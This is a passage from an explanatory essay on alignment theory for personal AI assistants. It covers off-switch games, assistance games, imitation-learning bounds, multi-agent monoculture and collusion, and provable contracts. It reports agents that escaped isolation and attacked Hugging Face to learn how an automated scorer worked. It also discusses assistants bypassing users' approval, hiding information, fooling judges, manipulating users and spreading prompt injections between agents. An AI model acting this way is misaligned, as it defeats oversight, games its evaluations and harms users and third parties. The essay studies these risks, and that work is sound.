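This is more than 30 only when e is below one in seven. Above that rate, a machine that maximises her expected payoff pays without asking. Acting without asking is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

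The threshold falls as the machine becomes surer of what its user wants. If it becomes 99% sure that she wants the bill paid, acting is worth 39 and waiting is worth 39.6 − 40.2e, so waiting is better only if she errs less than about once in 67 decisions. This weaker incentive to defer is dangerous only if the machine's confidence is unjustified.

The type of mistake also matters. If the user clicks "Allow" on everything, waiting is worth 30, the same as acting. The machine gains nothing by bypassing her, but the switch no longer protects her. If she blocks every bad payment but also refuses a fraction e of good ones, waiting is worth 36 × (1 − e), and the machine does better by bypassing her once e exceeds one in six.

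Designers can't solve this by making the machine extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident machine is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is of little use. They also assumed that the off switch is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants, but a personal AGI that reads its user's mail has many others. They warn that a machine with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

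Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) tried several models of limited human rationality and again found that the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. There the machine's incentive to ask comes from its learned rewards, and so depends on whether its designers set those rewards well.

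### When the assistant has seen more than the user

Even a user who never makes a mistake may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code that will delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

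| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. Even with a perfectly rational user, the best strategy is for the assistant to run the older code without asking and ask only about the newer code, which raises the average to 7/4.

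If the assistant told her which code it had, she would run only compatible code, for an average payoff of 2, which is better than either strategy. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person. In some games, however, giving the person more information or opening a limited channel between the players makes the best assistant defer less. Limited channels are the normal case for a personal AGI, which may have read ten thousand emails before it asks for approval in one line.

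*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes how an assistant could make what its user sees less informative. Garber and colleagues note that, in theory, assistance games can reward this tampering even when the training method has no flaws. A proof that an assistant maximises its user's payoff therefore doesn't rule out that it hides information from her.

### What her behaviour means

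An assistant also needs a model of how its user behaves, because the same action can mean different things. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the assistant concludes from one action depends on its model of the user's whole strategy.

Suppose the user leaves the builder's invoice unpaid for a week. The assistant initially puts the chance of a dispute at 10%, and it assumes she would certainly leave a disputed bill unpaid that long. If it estimates that she leaves 10% of undisputed bills unpaid for a week, the chance of a dispute rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%. If it estimates that she is forgetful and leaves 80% of them unpaid, the chance is only about 12%. An assistant with a wrong estimate of how often she pays late may pay a bill she is disputing, or bother her about one she forgot.

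### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how much the assistant's model of the person matters in the largest assistance game so far. Earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals, and theirs has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant helps a person build a house in the block-building video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point when either places or removes a block correctly, and lose one when either makes a mistake.

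A standard form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by preventing the person from building.

The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next moves, and a search program uses these predictions to compare plans.

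The assistant trained with simulated people. To build them, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five volunteers over 18 building sessions and compared eight ways of modelling a builder. Models that assumed people pursue their goal almost perfectly predicted the volunteers poorly and led to the worst assistants. The best approach combined imitation of the recordings with planning. With that simulated builder, the assistants compared as follows:

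| Assistant | Actions the simulated person took | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next move, like autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero could also learn from corrections, so when someone removed one wrong block, it might remove the others like it.

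This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but it isn't a formal guarantee. The network and the search only approximate the best strategy, and no theorem bounds how far off they are. A blueprint is also an unusually clear goal, because it is complete and never changes, and a program can count the mistakes.

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play the user and another judge whether the assistant completed the task. They expect less deception because the judge would be as capable as the assistant and would know the user's real goal. The assistant would still gain by fooling the judge, so some risk of deception would remain.

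### Deciding when to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to existing language models without further training. Its system, REVOIR, lists things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates her answers to a possible question and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of interrupting her. In the payment example, a question to a perfect judge is worth 36 − 30 = 6, so the assistant should ask only if the burden of interrupting her is less than 6.

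On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it used roughly a fifth as many questions. A language model played the users, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond. REVOIR also found that asking first is often pointless when the user can easily correct the result. An assistant can therefore sensibly draft an email without asking, but it should still ask before making a bank transfer.

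Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and they asked fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), however, the three models tested asked more often when their own beliefs were more uncertain, although one of them, GPT-4.1, had almost always acted without asking in the original study. An assistant that asks when it is unsure is therefore feasible, but users can't yet assume they have one. REVOIR doesn't guarantee this either, because it relies on a language model's estimates of the possible meanings, their weights and the payoffs.

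### Guardian Angels

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern proposes an assistant that emulates its user. Gwern's great-aunt stopped answering her own phone because of scams and now has her daughter screen her calls. He expects to be in a similar position once AI-run scams become good enough. He thinks today's chatbots can't protect him, because they have one personality for everybody and soon forget a user's corrections.

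A guardian angel would start as a general language model and train on one person's emails, chats and notes until it could predict what she would say and choose. It would keep training as she used it, a technique called dynamic evaluation, with a little older text mixed in to preserve its general abilities. Several versions of the model would make each prediction. If they disagreed, the system would treat the prediction as uncertain, ask her, and train on her answer. Gwern wants the questions to be frequent at first and then fall to a few difficult ones a day.

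Gwern estimates that dynamic evaluation costs more than three times as much as running a fixed model. He estimates that three versions would cost over six times as much as a fixed model, though his own rule of thumb implies at least nine. He recommends designing for a price above $1,000 a month at first and expects the price to fall. He planned a prototype for summer 2026 using about a gigabyte of his own writing, but the essay has no results from it.

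Gwern argues that imitating one person, with frequent check-ins, is an easier problem than AI alignment in general, which he doesn't claim to solve. He says the easier problem "has good solutions and regret bounds", and that this kind of imitation could make an assistant more than 99% autonomous. Regret is how much worse a learner does than the best fixed choice in hindsight. The bounds he mentions come from a method called DAgger.

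### The imitation bounds

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a program that imitates an expert for T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the program trains only on recordings of the expert, its error rate ε applies only to situations the expert encountered. One mistake can put it in a situation that no recording covers, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The chance of a first mistake is at most ε at each of the T steps, and that mistake could add a penalty of up to T, so the program's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

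With an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000. The bound is vacuous because the total loss over 1,000 steps can't exceed 1,000 anyway.

DAgger trains on the program's own mistakes:

1. The program learns from recordings of the expert.
2. It acts for itself and gets into new situations, including bad ones.
3. The expert labels each situation with what she would have done.
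4. The program trains again on all the labels so far, and the process repeats.

The extra cost is then at most uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If u is 1, then uTε = 1 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the bound is of order 1 instead of 1,000.

Ross and colleagues compared plain imitation with DAgger in a racing game. Plain imitation didn't improve with more data, because the expert's laps contained few recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program never fell off the track.

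A language model acting for a person doesn't clearly meet the theorem's conditions, one of which is that mistakes must be recoverable. If a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T and the bound returns to 1,000. A user can fix a bad draft, but she may never recover money the assistant sent to a criminal.

The expert also has to label every situation the program gets into. Even in the more favourable analysis, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to T, so if T is 1,000 steps, 1,000 rounds would need a million labels, ignoring constant factors. At ten answers a day, that would take the user about 274 years. Gwern hopes to need far fewer labels by choosing the most informative questions. This can speed up learning enormously in some cases, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The method would also fail when the assistant is confidently wrong, because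 it would have no reason to ask.

The theorem also requires a learning method whose regret shrinks towards zero. Such methods exist when the error has a single lowest point, as it did for the simple linear models in the racing game. Large neural networks don't have this property in general. Gwern writes that an agent need never repeat an error once someone has corrected it, but elsewhere he acknowledges that models often generalise poorly from facts they learn through further training.

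Finally, the theorem shows that the program will do nearly as well as the best imitation its model can achieve. It doesn't establish that ε is small, and nobody knows how good the model's best imitation of a whole person would be.

### Users who change, make mistakes and can be persuaded

Both theories assume a fixed user. In the basic assistance game the user's preferences, θ, never change, and DAgger's expert always gives the same kind of answer. If the user falls out with the builder, last year's approvals become misleading evidence of what the user wants. Gwern says an emulation's values need only drift slowly enough not to matter within one lifetime. But the person can change faster than that, for example after a divorce or a serious illness.

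An assistant that imitates its user also copies her faults. The bound limits how much worse the assistant does than the user, so if she makes 20 serious mistakes in 1,000 steps, the bound allows the assistant at least 21. Under the theorem, every departure from her behaviour is an error, even an improvement, whereas Gwern wants a guardian angel to produce what its user would, but better.

An assistance game can do better in principle, because the machine infers the user's goal from her behaviour. That requires knowing which behaviour was a mistake. A user who buys cigarettes every week may enjoy smoking or may be trying to quit, and her purchases look the same in both cases.

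Guaranteeing that an assistant doesn't manipulate its user is harder still. If she accepts its drafts for a year, her own answers may begin to resemble them. An emulation's error rate can fall for this reason, and the measurement doesn't distinguish it from the assistant becoming more like her. One of Gwern's principles is that a guardian angel must not manipulate its user or guide her in ways that don't come from her, but he doesn't offer a way to verify this. In the ideal assistance game, the machine gains nothing by changing the user's wishes, because the payoff depends on the original θ, but a real assistant has to infer θ from behaviour that it can influence.

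Outsiders can manipulate her too. Gwern speculates that an emulation would treat a prompt injection as its user treats a phishing email. But people fall for phishing, and a faithful copy of someone who trusts scammers would trust them too. His great-aunt's solution worked because her daughter's judgement differed from her own.

### Proofs about wishes and proofs about data

If an approved builder invoiced £4,200 for a £420 job, CaMeL would pay it. An ideal player of the assistance game would check with the user first if the loss she might suffer outweighed the trouble of asking. No data-flow rule can make that judgement, because it depends on what she wants. The imitation bound also covers any kind of unwanted action, including those nobody thought to forbid.

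A data-flow proof holds whatever the model outputs. The theorems about service assume that the assistant already maximises its user's payoff, or learns from her with small error, which is in doubt for a language model. They also cover only average outcomes, so they don't rule out the worst case that an attacker looks for.

Software proved correct could make some of the assumptions about the assistant more realistic. In the off-switch game, a machine can choose to bypass its user, but ordinary software outside the AI model could prevent this by holding the bank password and releasing a payment only with her approval. It could also hold each payment for a day so that she can cancel it. More of the assistant's mistakes would then be recoverable, as the DAgger bound requires, if she notices them in time.

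## When a billion personal AGIs act at once

A proof about one assistant covers only one user's affairs. If everyone on Earth has a personal AGI, as OpenAI plans, many will run on the same few models, bargain with each other and compete for the same goods. They can then do harm together even if each meets its specification.

### One failure in a million

Suppose a proof limits the chance of a harmful payment to one in a million per user per day. At that rate, a single user would wait about 2,700 years on average for a failure. OpenAI puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion. If they all used such an assistant every day, the proof would allow an average of up to 1,200 failures a day. If engineers added up the individual risks to show that the chance of any failure on a given day was below 1 in 100, they would need a limit of one in 120 billion per user.

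Failures average 1,200 a day whether or not they are related. If they are independent, almost every day brings between 1,100 and 1,300. At the other extreme, every assistant fails on the same day, once in a million days, and none fails on any other day. Each user faces the same risk in both cases. If a failure costs £420, independent failures cost about £500,000 a day, which banks could refund, while the single bad day costs £504 billion. A limit on each assistant's failure rate allows either pattern, so ruling out the second requires a separate proof about how failures are related.

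### Copies that fail together

Sharing a model pushes assistants towards the second pattern. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a small number of expensive models to power many AI agents, which would share the same weaknesses. If an electricity company redesigns its bills and a model misreads the new layout, every assistant using that model will misread it on the same morning.

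Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this effect with ten copies of a small open model that bet on two-choice questions. The correlation ρ between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. By a standard formula, N forecasters with this correlation are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

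independent forecasters. Ten copies are worth about 1.4, and so are a billion, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, at 70.2%.

Part of the cause is a common late stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Developers are unlikely to drop it, since it also makes assistants more helpful.

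Mixing models helped somewhat. Across four families of small models, the correlation averaged 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Larger models may differ less. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although different companies developed the models.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on how often independent models are expected to agree. Two unrelated models that are each right 70% of the time should agree on 58% of two-choice questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each gets 40% of the rest right, they will agree on 76% without influencing each other. The cause of the agreement matters less to a bank that receives all the claims at once, but it affects the remedy,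 because a second model adds little protection against bills that are hard for every model.

Users can't solve the problem by choosing carefully. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared method can look best to each person who adopts it yet leave people worse off overall than if they had used a variety of less accurate methods. Proved software has a similar weakness, because a billion users who split the cost of one verified kernel are all exposed to whatever its specification leaves out.

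Hammond and colleagues suggest using varied models, watching for correlated behaviour and releasing updates gradually. A developer that gave an update to 1% of its users first would limit an immediate fault to 12 million people. A gradual release wouldn't help against a hidden fault that an attacker triggers only after everyone has the update.

Assistants that exchange messages can also infect each other. In one simulation that Hammond and colleagues describe, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents. If every compromised assistant misled one more in each round, 31 rounds would reach 1.2 billion. CaMeL's separation of plans from data would block much of this because a message from another assistant can't add a step to a plan, although it could still contain a false account number.

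### Two assistants agree a price

When assistants interact, a proof about one often depends on how the others behave. Engineers handle this with assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that each part behaves well if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold, then check that the other parts' guarantees satisfy those assumptions.

For example, the user wants another job done, and her assistant negotiates the price with the builder's assistant. She will pay at most £450, and he will accept no less than £380. Neither assistant knows the other side's limit. Hers opens at £300 and his at £500, and both follow three rules:

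1. In the first round, move £10 towards the other side.
2. In each later round, move another £10 if the other side moved in the round before. Otherwise, stop.
3. Never go past the owner's limit.

Both assistants move in round one. Whenever both move in a round, rule 2 requires both to move in the next, until they meet or one reaches its limit. The £200 gap therefore shrinks by £20 a round, and they meet after ten rounds at £400, which is within both limits.

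The proof depends on the first rule. Without it, each assistant would promise to move if the other had already moved, and both could keep that promise by never moving.

Now the builder switches to another company's assistant, which stays at £500. The user's assistant moves once, to £310, and stops. The assistants reach no deal, although any price from £380 to £450 would have suited both people. The proof about her assistant is still correct, but one of its assumptions is now false. Only the £450 ceiling is still guaranteed, because her own software enforces it whatever the other side does.

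Removing the condition from rule 2 would make things worse for her, because her assistant would then raise its offer every round and the builder's assistant could wait for an offer of £450. If she had published the proof to reassure people, the builder would know in advance that he could get more by waiting.

Each side therefore needs evidence about the other's software. ARIA lists this among the open problems in its 2026 thesis for Safeguarded AI, because a proof is of little use unless the people relying on it trust it. The builder needs reason to believe that the proof applies to the assistant he is dealing with, and remote attestation could help with that. He also shouldn't learn the user's £450 limit. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could show that her assistant follows the three rules while keeping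 the limit secret. ARIA thinks adapting these techniques to the scale of the problem needs more research.

Some guarantees weaken in a predictable way when people combine them. A system has differential privacy with parameter ε if including one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 11%. If a hundred such systems use the same person's data, the factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. Engineers can calculate this loss in advance, but Hammond and colleagues say that much less is known about combining fairness guarantees, where many small disadvantages may fall on the same people.

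### Harm without a faulty assistant

Assistants can follow their owners' wishes and still produce a result that nobody wants. Hammond and colleagues divide such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues simulated drivers making way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right and another on pulling over to the left, a convention they attribute to India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each model had learned a sensible rule, so testing either one alone would have shown no fault.

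Conflict arises when goals differ. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. In a town with 2,000 tables and 1,500 parties who want to eat out, if each assistant books three tables, the first 666 parties take nearly all of them, and over 800 parties find nothing while most of the tables stand empty. If each assistant may hold only one table, every party gets one.

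This problem suits proof well, because limits on each assistant add up to a limit on the total. The same method works for savings. Hammond and colleagues warn that assistants that quickly move money to whichever bank pays most could cause financial instability. If a bank has a million customers and each assistant can withdraw at most £500 a day, the bank never has to pay out more than £500 million a day. But both limits require every assistant to comply, and they fail if one person can run five assistants under five names.

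Collusion is cooperation at someone else's expense, and it can't be measured by adding up individual actions. After German petrol stations began using software that adjusted prices automatically, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite. They think this strongly suggests that the programs learned to keep prices high. No single price broke a rule, so a specification against collusion would have to compare the prices with those that real competition would have produced, which nobody can observe.

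### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate without anyone planning it, though these agents were not personal assistants. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate during a test of their hacking skills. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

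Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks because of a flaw in the test. They tried to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which reached milestones that no member could have reached alone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based this account on six days that two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and METR says these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The approximate counts are probably more dependable than the explanation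 of why the agents being studied acted as they did.

Personal AGIs would work for different owners, so they would have less in common than agents trying to satisfy one scorer, but they might still face a common obstacle. If the same gatekeeper kept blocking payments for a million users, each assistant could gain from what the others had found out about it. Tests of one assistant at a time would miss this. Keeping assistants apart isn't realistic, since they have to talk to each other to agree on a price or book a table. A proof would have to cover what they may tell each other, which is much harder to specify than a ban on all communication.

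### A machine loyal to one person

An assistant can also harm outsiders by serving its user too well. Russell argues against machines loyal to only one person, because such a machine would hurt other people whenever its owner stood to gain. He doubts that laws would prevent this, since a capable machine would find the gaps in them.

Suppose paying the builder £420 from the joint account is worth +40 to the user and −100 to the other account holder, whose rent money it was. A loyal assistant pays, but one that counts both people equally doesn't, because 40 − 100 = −60. An assistant that gives the other holder's interests a weight w pays only if 40 − 100w > 0, which means w must be below 0.4.

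Setting w to 1 for everyone in the world creates a different problem, which Russell also recognises. Somebody elsewhere nearly always needs help more than the user needs a restaurant table, so her assistant would keep leaving her errands to help strangers. Few people would pay for such an assistant. The weight has to lie somewhere in between, and mathematics can't determine where.

Some owners will want to do harm. Altman and Pachocki want people to use a personal AGI "in whatever way they choose". If one in 100,000 of 1.2 billion users wanted to hurt someone badly, that would be 12,000 people. A proof that the assistant serves its owner faithfully would make the assistant more useful to them. Limits built into the hardware could stop some of this misuse.

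Checking each assistant separately leaves another gap, because an owner can divide a harmful job between several of them. A gatekeeper that checks only one part of the job may have no reason to block it. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which single models produced vulnerable code in fewer than 3% of attempts, while a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few safeguards, working together, succeeded in 43%.

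### Who writes the specification

The user, the developer and the state each have some claim to set the weight w, the number of tables and the list of forbidden requests. The user knows what she wants but has little incentive to protect strangers. The developer understands the system and can correct a mistake quickly, but could make its assistants favour shops that pay it a commission. The state can protect third parties, but it can use the same power against its critics.

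Hammond and colleagues describe a proposal that an assistant should not unjustifiably favour the user, the developer or society over the others. That is a reasonable aim, but someone has to decide what is justified. Developers already make such decisions when they train one model on many people's ratings. Hammond and colleagues cite a result showing that the standard way of doing this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that the users never voted to adopt. Under this rule, an option earns a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

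ARIA treats legitimacy as a research problem. It wants ways for the people affected to deliberate over acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences. These approaches may suit a power grid, where the people affected are fairly easy to identify. But a personal AGI affects different people with every message it sends, and they can't all take part in setting its rules.

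The examples above suggest one way to divide the job of setting limits. A user can set her own spending limit, because she bears most of the consequences. She can't easily judge how many tables an assistant should be allowed to hold, since that depends on how many other people want tables. A public body could set that kind of limit, and it would need figures on the total activity of all assistants but not on any individual user's.

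### Provable contracts

Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* proposes using provable contracts to control dealings between AI systems. These contracts build on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared ledger) that carry out payments automatically. A provable contract states its rules in a formal language such as Lean. Each participant proposes an action and attaches a proof that the rules allow it, and the software carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Such contracts would govern negotiations, auctions and elections that involve many AGIs and people, and "metacontracts" would limit what other contracts may do.

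In the negotiation over the builder's price, a contract could require each side to move its offer by £10 a round or leave. The stubborn assistant could then no longer wait at £500, though it could still leave without a deal. The contract would turn an assumption about the assistant's behaviour into a rule that software enforces.

A contract could instead collect both limits in secret and, if they overlap, set the price halfway between them. With limits of £450 and £380, the price is £415. If the user's assistant claims that her limit is £400, the price falls to £390. If the builder's assistant claims £430 while hers is honest, it rises to £440. If both exaggerate, the stated limits no longer overlap and the deal fails. Hammond and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when each side alone knows what a deal is worth to it, no rules for voluntary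 trade can in general guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. A proof checker can confirm that an assistant followed the rules, but it can't check the owner's true limit.

The restaurants are an easier case. A contract could refuse a person's second booking for the same evening if it could tell whether two assistants belonged to the same person. Petrol prices are harder because the contract would need the missing definition of collusion.

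Provable contracts have an advantage against misuse because a bank or laboratory can enforce them without relying on the owner's computer. If a bank accepts only payments with a valid proof, even a criminal running an unrestricted model on an old laptop has to supply one. But the contracts protect only the services that adopt them, so they wouldn't stop the same criminal from using the model to write a threatening letter.

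A contract also controls only the actions that pass through it. OpenAI's agents communicated in a way that OpenAI hadn't intended, and rules for the approved channels wouldn't have covered that communication. Omohundro accepts that his scheme depends on secure hardware and software, and says that regulating AI is impossible without them. He also says that provable contracts will have to fit into the legal system. For instance, if a court finds that a builder tricked a customer into an agreement, it must be able to order the builder to refund her, even though every step had a valid proof.

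Mistakes do more damage when systems act quickly. Omohundro opposes having people approve each action, because people are slow and an AGI could manipulate or blackmail them. He wants people to write the rules beforehand. But if a billion assistants used one faulty contract, it could make a billion bad payments before anyone noticed. Stock exchanges limit this kind of damage with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, and Hammond and colleagues also suggest ways to undo agents' actions. A payment contract could hold money for a day and stop all transfers if users reported 12,000 failures, ten times the expected number. This would catch a failure shared by every assistant, but it would also let anyone who could file 12,000 false reports stop everybody's payments.
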